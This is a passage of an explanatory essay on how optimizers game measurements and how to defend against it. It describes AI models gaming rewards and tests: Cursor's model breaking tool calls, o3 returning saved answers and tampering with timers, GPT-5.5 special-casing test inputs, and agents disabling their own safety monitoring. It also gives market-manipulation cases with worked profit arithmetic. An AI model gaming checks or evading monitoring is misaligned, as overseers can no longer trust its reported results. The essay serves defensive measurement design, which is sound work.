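Users probably did object to broken tool calls and needless questions, but neither lowered the reward. Cursor discarded the records of the broken calls, and a question contained no edit for the reward function to penalize. The post credits the company's monitoring with catching the fall in edits and mentions no complaints from users. It also reasons, correctly, that raising a reward must produce a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but both failures happened because this reward did not.

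Developers can also catch gaming in simulated training, where there are no users to complain. For some of Composer 2.5's simulated tasks, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and rewarded the model for rebuilding it. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file, and in another it reconstructed an outside library's interface from its compiled code. Cursor found both cases with automated monitoring tools.

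Faults can grow quickly under the five-hour cycle, which can run 33 times in a week. If a fault made broken calls 10 percent more common in each cycle, they would grow from 1 percent of responses to about 23 percent in a week, and a monthly review would come far too late. The short cycle also means that a repair can reach users within hours.

Live use provides evidence that a simulation lacks, such as whether people keep the code or stop using the product. Developers need to track that evidence separately from the reward, as Cursor did with the rate of edits. They also need to prevent the system from tampering with its own monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents in which agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring.

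Cursor's account is strong evidence that both failures happened, because the people who wrote it ran the system and had little to gain by inventing them. It doesn't include the rate of broken calls or an estimate of the harm to users, so it can't show how serious the failures were.

### Timing a program on a graphics chip

A timer seems harder to game than a user's reaction. Researchers have tested this by asking AI systems to write faster kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs). The goal is to reduce the time a kernel needs to produce a correct answer in normal use. The usual score is the speedup, which is a reference program's running time divided by the new kernel's. A kernel that takes 2 milliseconds when the reference takes 3 has a speedup of 1.5.

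A GPU speed test can show a false speedup for several reasons. The main processor queues jobs and carries on while the GPU works through them, so a timer that doesn't wait for the GPU to finish can miss some of the work. Each run is so short that the test repeats it, often with the same input, which lets a program reuse an answer saved from an earlier run. A separate check compares the answer with the reference program's, but a weak check can let a wrong answer pass. A speedup can also be false because the timer was changed or because the reference program is slower than it needs to be.

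The cases below involved real chips and clocks, but they come from research and tests. None of the sources reports that a customer relied on a falsely timed kernel.

### False speedups in 2025

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and an evolutionary search to write kernels for CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. The company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels noticed that the system had found a way round the test. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologised and said that a flaw in the test program's memory handling had in some cases let kernels avoid the check for correct answers. Those kernels hadn't done the work, though their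 measured times may have been accurate.

The company's researchers then examined how much such loopholes mattered. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a revised system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing problems. Its average speedup was 3.13 times over all the tasks but 1.49 times after they removed tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

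*CUDA-L1*, also from 2025, trained a language model by reinforcement learning with speedup as the reward. Its abstract reports an average speedup of 17.7 times across KernelBench's 250 tasks and a maximum of 449 times. The developers later reported an average of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42. A single speedup of 449 times adds about 1.8 to an average across 250 tasks but hardly changes the median.

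Outside programmers who reran some of the kernels reported that the timer didn't always wait for all the work to finish, that stored data survived from one run to the next, and that some kernels used speed settings the reference program could also have used. One of them picked five problems at random and found speedups below 1.5 once these errors were gone. The developers replied that they had corrected the timing and added fairer comparisons.

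METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, found false speed scores in its own tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast kernel. Its program instead returned the answer the scoring software had already computed. It also interfered with the timing, so it appeared to take almost no time.

METR found some form of gaming in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on a set of research tasks, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program there. On one of those research tasks, o3 eventually gamed the score in every run.

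METR's staff looked for unusually high scores and read those runs by hand. This doesn't work when the score can't go above 1, so for such tasks they had another model search the records and then checked the runs it flagged themselves. They compared the two methods on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reading the high-scoring runs turned up three real cases, and the monitoring model found four, including two of those three. If reading high-scoring runs finds half of all cases, as it did with the monitoring model's four, there were six in total and both methods missed one. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and it would be too low if subtle cases escaped both methods.

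Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. Even when the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 gamed it in 14 of 20 attempts. After its agents reported implausibly large speedups by returning saved answers, *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) put rules against gaming into every agent's instructions. METR's result is a reason to repair the test as well as add such rules.

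Another possible response is to leave out doubtful results. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR excluded 17 kernels that used several queues, because it couldn't time them properly. That was reasonable in an evaluation. But if a training program dropped such kernels and penalised slow ones, the model could avoid the penalty by writing kernels that couldn't be timed, just as Composer could avoid penalties by making broken tool calls.

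### How timing practice changed

Testers now compare reported times with the shortest time the hardware allows. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* works through an example for an NVIDIA H100, a chip used for AI. Multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion a second, so the calculation needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but this can happen during the calculation, so it doesn't raise the minimum. Any reported time below that minimum must be wrong, but the check can't catch a false time above it.

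The lab also made the tasks longer. Some had lasted only microseconds, so the time needed to start a kernel could hide differences in calculation speed. One task took 0.013 milliseconds. If 0.010 of that was starting time, a kernel that calculated twice as fast would take 0.0115 milliseconds and appear only 1.13 times as fast. The new version of the task takes 6.97 milliseconds, so the same kernel would appear almost twice as fast.

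*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a stricter test from NVIDIA. During the test's development, 14.5 percent of the submissions from the team's AI agents were flagged for gaming. The table lists the test's main protections.

| Source of a false or unreliable time | Protection |
|---|---|
| Work outside the timed queue | ban extra queues and wait for hidden work |
| Answers saved from earlier runs | copy the inputs to new memory addresses and clear the chip's cache before each timed run |
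| Changes to the timer | check that the timing functions are unaltered |
| Less precise arithmetic | allow smaller errors in the answer |
| Changes in the chip's speed | fix its clock rate and average three trials of 50 timed runs |

A language model also reads every submission, and people review any kernel that might become a new standard for comparison. The ban on extra queues does exclude some legitimate programs.

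The score itself no longer rewards impossible speed. Let T be the kernel's time, B the time of an already optimized program and L the hardware limit. The score is

(B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L)).

If the limit L is 50 microseconds and B is 100, a kernel that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that takes 50 scores 1. A time below 50 leads to an inspection instead of a higher score. Sometimes the limit will be wrong, because the researchers calculate it from the size of the data and ignore shortcuts that particular values allow.

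Even with accurate timing, a benchmark needs a good check of the answers and a fair reference program. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. All the test inputs were between 0 and 1, so the correct output was always the same as the input. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned the input unchanged whenever it had the size used in the test. It scored a 374-fold speedup. Like Volkswagen's software, the program used a known feature of the test to decide when to behave differently.

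Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The ReLU program fails on the negative inputs. They also switched on a standard speed setting in the reference program. With these changes, the average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models they tested in May 2026, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than the reference on average.

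Most of that fall did not come from gaming. On tasks that combine several operations, the fairer reference program alone cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only to 0.85. The hidden tests had a larger effect on single operations, cutting the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17 before the reference program was changed. The models wrote these kernels without seeing any test results, so the figures don't show what an agent could achieve by measuring and revising its work.

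By August 2026, protecting the timer had become a normal part of designing such tests, but gaming continued. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for a different kind of AI chip, includes timer protection in its specification and rejects runs whose timing can no longer be trusted. GSO, a test of speed improvements to real software projects, added a separate detector for gaming. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that up to 30 percent of a model's attempts on GSO gamed the test and still passed the checks for correct answers.

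*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) measures each kernel inside the complete AI software that would use it, and keeps the timer and the accuracy check in separate processes that the kernel can't reach. A saved answer or a hidden queue is much less useful there because the rest of the software has to wait for the kernel's real output.

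## Setting the price that trades are settled on

A market price is made from trades, and every trader can add to them. Nobody can therefore put the price out of traders' reach, the way a test designer can put a timer where the program being tested can't reach it.

Contracts, funds and loans rely on a recorded price, called the reference price, to work out who owes what. An option on a share index pays out according to the index's level on the day the option expires. A fund values its holdings at the day's closing prices, and investors buy in or cash out at that value. A lender that takes digital tokens as security uses a price feed, an automated stream of recent prices, to decide how much a customer may borrow.

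The target quantity is the price at which ordinary buyers and sellers would trade a reasonable amount of the asset. The exchange records trades, and a rule determines which ones count, such as those in the last half hour. A formula then combines these into a single reference price. The optimizer is a trader who gains from the reference price through a linked position, which is another holding whose value depends on that price. Nobody scores the trader on the price itself, and the trader may want it to be higher or lower.

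### When moving the price pays

Moving a price costs money, so it pays only if the gain on the linked position exceeds the cost of moving the price. Suppose a share trades at $100, and every 100,000 shares bought in a hurry raise the price by $1. To raise it by Δ dollars, a trader buys 100,000 × Δ shares and overpays by Δ/2 on average. If the price then falls back and the trader sells the shares at $100, the loss is

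100,000 × Δ × Δ/2 = 50,000 × Δ².

Let q be the number of dollars that the linked position gains when the reference price rises by $1. The push pays if

q × Δ > 50,000 × Δ².

With q at 100,000, a push of $1 earns $100,000 and costs $50,000. A push of $2 earns $200,000 and costs $200,000, leaving no profit. The most profitable push is $1, which makes $50,000. The recorded change M is then $1, the change V in the share's value is zero, and the error e is $1.

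If the linked position were half as large, the most profitable push would be 50 cents and would earn $12,500, a quarter of the original profit. If the market were twice as deep, so that it took 200,000 shares to move the price by $1, the original position would earn half as much. The most attractive targets are therefore thinly traded assets with large contracts linked to them.

In this model, a small enough push is always profitable, because halving the push halves the gain but cuts the cost to a quarter. In practice, trading fees and the risk of a fine make small pushes unprofitable. Real prices also don't follow the model exactly, and some of the rise may last.

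### Athena and the last two seconds

At the end of each trading day, Nasdaq holds a closing auction. It collects orders to buy and sell at the close and finds the single price at which the most shares can trade. If buyers want more shares than sellers are offering, Nasdaq announces the imbalance, and other traders can send orders that trade only against the excess demand.

Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency trading firm in New York, used such orders. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2014), found that the firm's algorithm, code-named Gravy, placed many rapid trades in the final two seconds of almost every trading day for six months, manipulating the closing prices of thousands of stocks. According to the law firm White & Case, these trades often moved the price enough for Athena's order in the auction to be filled at a better price.

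Suppose a firm plans to sell 10,000 shares in the auction. It first buys 8,000 shares at $20.00 without moving the price. In the final two seconds it buys the other 2,000 at an average of $20.05, which pushes the price up to $20.10. If the auction price follows the last trades to $20.10, the firm makes 10 cents on each of the 8,000 shares and 5 cents on each of the 2,000, or $900 in total. Without the push, it would have sold at $20.00 and made nothing.

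Two seconds are less than a hundredth of one percent of a normal US trading day, which lasts 23,400 seconds. According to White & Case, Athena refined its algorithms until they made up more than 70 percent of Nasdaq's trading volume in the affected shares during those two seconds. It could do this without a large share of the whole day's trading.

Athena paid a $1 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to Fox Business' *Firm paying $1M in SEC's first manipulation case against high-speed trading firm*. The trading took place in a live market, and the account of it comes from the regulator that investigated it. Because Athena settled, no court tested the evidence. The size of the penalty also doesn't show how much Athena gained.

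### Jane Street and the Indian bank index

Options on the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, pay out on expiry day according to the closing index. On July 3, 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, issued its *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group* (2025) against Jane Street, a large American trading firm. SEBI alleged that four Jane Street entities had distorted the index on 18 expiry days between January 2023 and March 2025, according to Kansal's *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (2025).

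SEBI's main example is January 17, 2024. Indian accounts use the crore, which is ten million, and the summary by Legal 500, a legal directory, gives these figures from the order:

| Time | Alleged trading | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 | bought bank shares and futures | ₹4,370 crore |
| 9:15 to 11:47 | increased its options bet on a falling index | from ₹7,311 crore to ₹39,426 crore |
| Later that day | sold shares and futures | ₹5,372 crore |
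| Result | profit | ₹735 crore |

Each options amount is the size of a direct bet against the index that would gain or lose as much on a small move. By late morning, a 1 percent fall in the index would have earned Jane Street about ₹394 crore on its options and lost it about ₹44 crore on the shares and futures it had bought that morning. According to SEBI, the morning purchases raised the index, and so the price at which Jane Street could bet against it, and the later sales helped push the index down.

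This strategy targeted the index's level during the day, which options traders use to set their prices. SEBI alleged that it was used on 15 days. For the other three days, SEBI alleged what it calls "Extended Marking the Close", in which heavy trading late in the session moves the closing price.

The alleged cost was small compared with the gain. Jane Street lost nearly ₹2 billion on its share and futures trading over the 15 days, according to Informist's *SEBI bars Jane Street entities from securities market on index manipulation*. SEBI regarded these losses as the cost of the scheme and did not deduct them from the ₹48.4 billion that it called unlawful gains. Fortune (2025) reported that this sum was about $570 million and that the firm had made $4.3 billion from trading in India in a little over two years, so the alleged gains were about 13 percent of the total. Informist also reported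 that SEBI alleged at least three more cases after the firm had received a warning, involving the Nifty 50, a broader index.

Jane Street told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that it had not manipulated the market (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm argued that earlier reviews by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange had found no evidence against it (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026).

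A trader can have an innocent reason to buy bank shares while betting on a fall in the index. If option prices imply a higher index than share prices do, the trader can buy the shares, take the opposite position in options and keep the difference. Jane Street has described its trading as this kind of index arbitrage. But the two sides of an arbitrage are normally the same size, and by SEBI's figures, the options exposure the firm added that morning was more than seven times its purchases of shares and futures. That mismatch is the strongest evidence in the order. It shows that the firm stood to gain from a fall in the index, but not how far its own trades moved the index.

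Answering that second question requires detailed records of what everyone else was doing, and the two sides are now arguing about such records. Jane Street wants order logs with times, prices, quantities and the other party to each trade. Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026) reports SEBI's reply that the firm already had enough material to answer the allegations and should explain its trading. SEBI considers the names of the other parties irrelevant because it does not allege collusion with them.

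Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal finished hearing this dispute on October 21, 2026, and reserved its order. News reports show no decision by early December. SEBI issued its 2025 order before hearing the firm's side. It lifted its temporary trading ban after the firm put the disputed sum in escrow, and it told the tribunal that it was still investigating. The case is therefore a detailed allegation about real trading, and no tribunal has yet ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated the index.

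### Mango Markets and the price behind a loan

Mango Markets was a lending and trading service that ran as software on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million of other users' digital assets from it by raising the price of its token, MNGO. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes how he traded with himself and then borrowed against contracts whose value depended on the token's price.

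A simplified example shows why this could pay. A trader opens two accounts with $5 million in each. One account buys contracts on 100 million tokens from the other at 4 cents a token. The trader then buys tokens on the outside exchanges that supply the price feed until the price reaches 54 cents. The first account now shows a gain of 50 cents a token, or $50 million. If the service lends 80 percent of that gain, the trader can withdraw $40 million.

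When the price falls back to 4 cents, the contracts no longer cover the loan. The trader abandons both accounts, losing the $10 million in deposits. If the tokens bought to raise the price lose another $3 million, the trader keeps $27 million. The second account owes $50 million to the first on paper, but the service can't collect more than the deposit.

The feed in this example reports the latest price correctly, but a lender needs to know how much it could get by selling the collateral. Nobody would pay 54 cents each for 100 million tokens in a market where a few million dollars can move the price so far. The formula overvalues the collateral because it multiplies the price of a small trade by the size of a huge position.

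In 2024, a jury found Eisenberg guilty of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong place to try them. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, reasoning that the platform had no terms of use and that prosecutors had not shown that its "borrow" function created a duty to repay. He also found that Eisenberg had misrepresented nothing, because the platform itself measured the value of the collateral.

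Prosecutors appealed the acquittal and filed their argument on December 22, 2025. They point to Mango's user guide, which said borrowers had to pay interest and keep enough collateral in their accounts. They also argue that the software was no different from a bank's automated loan program and that the people who controlled it could pause it. As far as news reports show, the appeals court had not ruled by early December 2026.

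The acquittal does not make it lawful to move a price in order to profit elsewhere. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge took what Mango's software allowed into account only when assessing conduct on Mango, and judged the alleged manipulation on other platforms by its effect on the wider market. For a builder, the technical facts matter more than the verdict. Eisenberg called his trading a legal strategy that exploited a design flaw, and neither side disputes that the design let him take the money.

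### Betting on a thermometer

Some trades are settled on readings from physical instruments. On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as a certain weather station recording at least 22 °C on a certain day. Reports in 2026 alleged that someone had tampered with a weather sensor in Paris whose readings settled such contracts. If the reports are true, that person gamed the measurement directly, by warming or otherwise disturbing the sensor.

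Suppose the forecast high is 18 °C, and a contract that pays $1 for a high of 22 °C costs 5 cents. A gambler spends $1,000 on 20,000 contracts, then warms the sensor by 4 °C for one minute at the hottest time of day. The recorded high reaches 22 °C and the contracts pay $20,000. A stock trader has to outbid other people to change a price, but this gambler needs only a source of heat and a willingness to risk getting caught.

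Settling the bet on the day's maximum temperature makes it easier to manipulate than settling it on the average. If the station records one reading a minute, there are 1,440 readings in a day, and a single false one raises the day's average by only 0.003 °C but raises the maximum by the full 4 °C. Using the highest ten-minute average would reduce the effect to 0.4 °C, although the gambler could then warm the sensor for ten minutes.

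An allegation like this is easier to check than one about a share price, because investigators can compare the station's minute-by-minute record with those of nearby stations. A jump of several degrees at one station, followed by a quick return to normal, would be strong evidence of a disturbance. It wouldn't identify the cause, since vehicle exhaust could also warm a sensor, but betting records showing large purchases shortly before the jump would help to do so. Without such evidence, the Paris case should count as an allegation.

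### Strategies that people wrote and strategies that programs learn

| Case | What was moved | Who devised the strategy | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athena | closing prices of shares | the firm | regulator's findings, settled without admission |
| Jane Street | share index | the firm, if SEBI is right | contested allegation |
| Mango Markets | price of a token | one trader | events largely agreed, crime disputed |
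| Paris sensor | temperature reading | a person, if the reports are right | allegation |

All four cases involved systems in real use, but people devised the alleged strategy in each, even where software carried out the trades. Like the Volkswagen case, they are therefore weak evidence about learning algorithms.

None of these sources documents a trading program that learned to move a reference price in a live market. Such a program could exist unnoticed, because a list of trades looks the same whether an engineer or a training process chose the strategy. An investigator would need the program's reward and training history to tell which it was.

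A badly chosen reward could teach a program to do this even if it held no contract linked to the price. Suppose a program owns 100,000 shares, and its daily reward is the change in their value at the closing price. If it buys 1,000 more in the last second and the close rises by 10 cents, the reward goes up by about $10,000. The price falls back the next morning, so the next day's reward is lower by about the same amount.

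Over a long period, these gains and losses cancel out, except for the gain from the push on the last day. The program therefore gains most if someone compares programs on a fixed date, such as the end of the month, and keeps the best one. Valuing the shares at the average price over the following day would remove most of the incentive to push the price.

Whether a program can learn the trick also depends on how it trains. If it trains on a file of old prices, its orders don't move those prices, so buying at the close has no effect on its reward. A simulated market can include a price response, but a program that learned to exploit it would be a simulated case, and the result would depend on how strongly the simulation's author assumed prices react. A program that keeps learning while it trades real money has the best chance of learning that its own purchases raise its score, because real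 prices respond to its orders.

### What averaging does

The simplest defence is to replace the last price with an average over a longer period. A time-weighted average gives every second equal weight. If a trader raises the price by 1 percent for 2 seconds of a 30-minute window, the average rises by

1% × 2 / 1,800 ≈ 0.001%.

On a $100 share, this is about a tenth of a cent. If the contract used the last price and the push came at the very end, the settlement price would move by the whole dollar.

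A median over time is even less sensitive to a short push, but it jumps to the pushed price once the push lasts for more than half the window. The table assumes that the price is otherwise steady and that the push lasts until the end of the window.

| How long the 1% push lasts | Last price | Time-weighted average | Median over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1% | 0.001% | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 1% | 0.33% | 0 |
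| 20 minutes | 1% | 0.67% | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 1% | 1% | 1% |

As the bottom row shows, averaging doesn't stop a trader who can trade throughout the window, because if every price in the window is 1 percent too high, any average of them is also 1 percent too high.

Averaging helps only by making the push more expensive, and the added cost depends on how quickly the price recovers. In the earlier example, a $1 push cost $50,000. If other traders bring the price back to normal within a minute, the manipulator has to repeat the push 30 times, at a cost of $1.5 million. The best possible profit falls from $50,000 to about $1,700, which fees could easily wipe out. But if the price stays up, one purchase at the start of the window raises the whole average and costs no more than before.

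A trader with a larger linked position can afford the repeated pushes. If q is 1 million instead of 100,000, the best push is 33 cents, held for all 30 minutes, and the profit is about $167,000. SEBI alleged a similar pattern. Legal 500 reports that SEBI accused Jane Street of selling aggressively through the final 60 minutes on three days. During the period SEBI examined, the exchange calculated a share's closing price from trades in the last half hour, weighted by volume, so the alleged selling covered that entire half hour.

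A short burst of heavy trading can distort a volume-weighted average. If the 2-second push comes with trades that make up 5 percent of the window's volume, it raises the volume-weighted average by 0.05 percent, about 45 times as much as it raises the time-weighted one. A trader can create that volume cheaply by trading with another account they control, unless the exchange finds and excludes those trades. A time-weighted average ignores volume, but it gives quiet minutes, when a small order can move the price, as much weight as busy ones.

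### Auctions, several feeds and limits

Unlike an average, a closing auction gathers many people's orders into a single moment, so a trader needs a much larger order to move the price. Announcing an imbalance also lets others trade against it. Athena got around some of this protection by moving prices in the ordinary market just before the auction. Some exchanges therefore make a last-second push harder to time by ending the auction at a random moment or extending it when the price has moved too far.

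Price feeds often take the median of several sources. With five independent sources, a trader who moves two of them can shift the median no further than the highest or lowest of the other three prices. Moving three gives the trader control of the median. But sources are often less independent than they look. Five data companies that all copy one exchange amount to a single source. Even a price change on one of several separate exchanges spreads to the rest, because other traders buy the token where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive. A median therefore protects well against a broken feed, but much less against manipulation of a token that hardly trades anywhere.

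A lender can also limit how much it lends against such a token. If selling all the tokens a customer has pledged would bring in only $2 million, a loan of $1 million is fairly safe whatever price the feed shows. The lender has to base that estimate on weeks of trading, since someone raising the price can also place orders that make the market look deep.

Position limits apply the same idea to contracts by restricting the size of the linked position. The price is still as easy to move, but in the simple model, halving the position cuts the profit to a quarter. Traders can get round a limit by splitting the position between companies or holding part of it on another exchange, so the limit has to apply to the combined position of everyone under common control. Limits also restrict firms that need a large position to offset a real risk.

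### Watching both markets at once

A supervisor who looks at only one market may see nothing wrong. In the shares and futures, Jane Street appeared to be a large trader that lost money over the 15 days, which people would not expect of a manipulator. In the options, it appeared to be a trader whose bets did well. The allegation makes sense only if the supervisor compares the loss in the shares and futures with the gain in the options.

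Smaller cases have the same structure. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reports that SEBI accused two related firms of distorting prices with alternating futures trades to profit in options. The firms allegedly chose smaller, less heavily traded shares, where the simple model predicts that a given amount of money will move the price furthest.

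Surveillance can produce false alarms, because honest firms also trade in both markets to balance their risks. One useful test is whether the price reverses afterwards. If a share closes at $101 and opens at $100 the next morning without any news, the closing price was probably wrong. Prices often reverse by chance, so a supervisor needs data from many days. Suppose the close moved in a firm's favour and then reversed on 100 of 120 days, when chance would produce about 60. Such a count typically varies by only 5 or 6 days, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

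The firm might still have an honest explanation. A trader who spots temporary price gaps and bets that they will close also profits when prices reverse. To tell this kind of trading from manipulation, the supervisor has to check whether the price moved before or after the firm's orders. That requires the timed records of everyone's orders, which Jane Street and SEBI are arguing about.

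## Building and auditing a measurement that will be optimized

The same seven steps can protect a measurement whether the optimizer is a fan program, a carmaker or a trader. The builder takes the first four while designing the measurement and continues the last three for as long as the system runs.

### 1. List every link that the optimizer can reach

Write down each link between the target quantity and the final figure, and ask whether anything the optimizer does could change it. Physical influence counts as well as write access. For the fan program in the workshop, the list might look like this:

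| Link | How the program could change it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Air at the sensor | blow clean air at it | move the sensor away from the fans |
| Sensor settings | alter the zero point over the network | lock the settings |
| Log | edit or delete entries | keep the log on another computer |
| Exclusion rule | let dust build up in the hour that doesn't count | measure that hour too |
| Formula | let dust build up for half the day if the figure is a median | use an average |

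Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, already lock their sensors. The first edition of IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for these plants' safety systems, requires write protection on smart sensors to prevent accidental remote changes, unless a safety review allows otherwise (IEC, 2003). Switches that bypass a safety function need a key or password.

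A list contains only the routes that somebody thought of, so the builder should also try to game the measurement before the optimizer does. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that automates this for learned rewards. The program generates behaviour that the reward model scores highly, a person labels it, and the model is corrected before an agent trains on its scores. The program also generates behaviour that is novel, that scores badly or for which the model's predictions are uncertain. In a simulated navigation task with simulated users, the resulting agent never entered an unsafe state, while agents trained with older methods failed 75 percent of the time. In a real workshop, an engineer could spend an afternoon trying to lower the reading without cleaning the air.

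Some ways of influencing a measurement, such as trading in a market whose prices it uses, have to stay open. In these cases the builder can only make gaming the measurement more expensive, for example by averaging prices.

### 2. Keep control and scoring apart

If a program steers by the same sensor its owner uses to judge it, a fault in that sensor misleads both. Process plants have the same problem when their control and safety systems share a sensor. The control system keeps levels, temperatures and pressures near their targets, and the safety system shuts the process down if they go too far.

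IEC's guidance on the standard (2003) gives the example of a tank with one level sensor for both control and safety. If the sensor fails and reads low, the controller opens the valve to add more liquid. The safety system receives the same low reading, so it does nothing as the tank overfills. The standard grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the most demanding, and the guidance says that a single shared sensor is difficult to justify even at level 1.

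Plants therefore usually give the control system and the safety system separate sensors, separate valves or other equipment that acts on the process, separate computers to make the decisions, and separate wiring. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) lists the reasons. Separation reduces the number of faults that can disable both systems, and it lets engineers make frequent changes to the control system without disturbing the safety system. It also makes the safety system easier to test, analyse and secure against intruders. In *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low/undefined safety integrity*, Britain's safety regulator, HSE, asks for independence "wherever reasonably practicable" even for less critical functions.

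In the workshop, the program could use one dust sensor to guide its actions while the owner scores it on another. A fault in the first sensor would then show up in the score. But a program that learns from the score can still learn to influence the second sensor, so the owner also needs an independent check.

The IEC suggests sending a copy of the safety sensor's signal to the control system, which can compare it with its own sensor's signal to detect faults. A learning program should not receive the scoring signal this way, because it could learn to make the two sensors agree. A separate program can compare them instead.

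Two sensors of the same type make maintenance mistakes less likely, but they are more likely than sensors of different types to fail together from causes such as corrosion or a plugged connection.

Many plants use three sensors and act when two of them agree. Suppose each sensor has a 1 percent chance of missing a real danger and a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm, and the sensors fail independently:

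| Arrangement | Misses a danger | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can act | 0.01% | 2% |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Dowell (2021), in *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors*, explains that plants adopted two-out-of-three voting mainly to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. It also helps them find faults, because an alarm can sound when one sensor differs from the middle reading by, say, more than 5 percent for more than 5 minutes.

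The benefit shrinks when the sensors share a fault, which engineers call a common cause failure. If a tenth of each sensor's missed dangers came from a cause that affected all three, the voting system would miss about 0.12 percent of dangers, four times as many as in the table. Adding more sensors of the same type would hardly help.

When sensors share a fault, a system can even reject the one that is right. In November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing over northern Spain. It had three sensors for the angle at which air meets the aircraft. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, two of them stuck at nearly the same value, about 4.5 degrees, and the flight computers based their calculations on those two. As the aircraft gained speed, the computers began to treat 4.5 degrees as dangerously close to a stall and pushed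 the nose down. About a minute later, they rejected the third sensor because it disagreed with the others. The aircraft lost up to 4,000 feet a minute before the crew stopped the descent.

The European aviation regulator's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (EASA, 2015) required airlines to replace the two main sensors with a type less prone to blockage. It let them keep one of the old type as the standby, so an aircraft could carry two different designs. In an earlier case described by EASA (2012), all the sensors on an Airbus A330 became blocked during a climb, so there was no correct reading to compare them with.

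No optimizer caused these faults, but an optimizer can have the same effect as a shared fault. One fan can blow clean air over three dust sensors on the same wall, and all three will show low dust. The sensors should be far enough apart that no single action can change the readings of two of them.

Some plants use the same three sensors for both control and safety. Dowell notes that this violates the principle of independence, but calculates that the three sensors together would fail to respond about one time in 1,800, which is good enough for levels 1 and 2. The result depends on conditions such as repairing detected faults within 72 hours. His model covers drift, failed signals and calibration mistakes, but not a controller that learns to push all three readings in the same direction.

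### 3. Make a missing record cost as much as a failure

A record can go missing because an instrument broke or because somebody gained from losing it, and the log often doesn't show which. To remove that gain, the exclusion rule should score a missing or invalid record no higher than an honest failure. Cursor's coding model learned to break its tool calls because a dropped record was worth more than a failed task.

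Official air monitoring in the United States has had a similar weakness. The rules have typically let each monitor miss up to 25 percent of its required readings in a quarter, and federal regulators have ignored the missing days. Suppose a monitor must take 100 readings, and 75 would be 8 and 25 would be 20. The true average is 11, but an operator who omits the 25 worst readings reports 8. If every missing reading counted as 20, the reported average would still be 11, and the operator would gain nothing by omitting them.

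This rule is harsh on an operator whose instrument breaks on a clean day. A backup instrument or a fixed number of repeat measurements would reduce the harm, as long as the operator can't choose which results to repeat.

The share of excluded records should appear next to the score, broken down by reason and by version of the system. If 2 percent of 1,000 weekly records are normally excluded, the weekly count will usually fall between about 11 and 29. A week with 35 exclusions needs an explanation, even if the score is excellent. When two versions run side by side, the sample ratio test used for websites can show whether one is losing more records than the other.

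### 4. Vary the time, place and conditions of tests

Some American air monitors run only once every three, six or twelve days, on a published schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that, under the one-day-in-six schedule, the air was significantly worse when the monitors were off. Pollution fell briefly on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped cause the drop.

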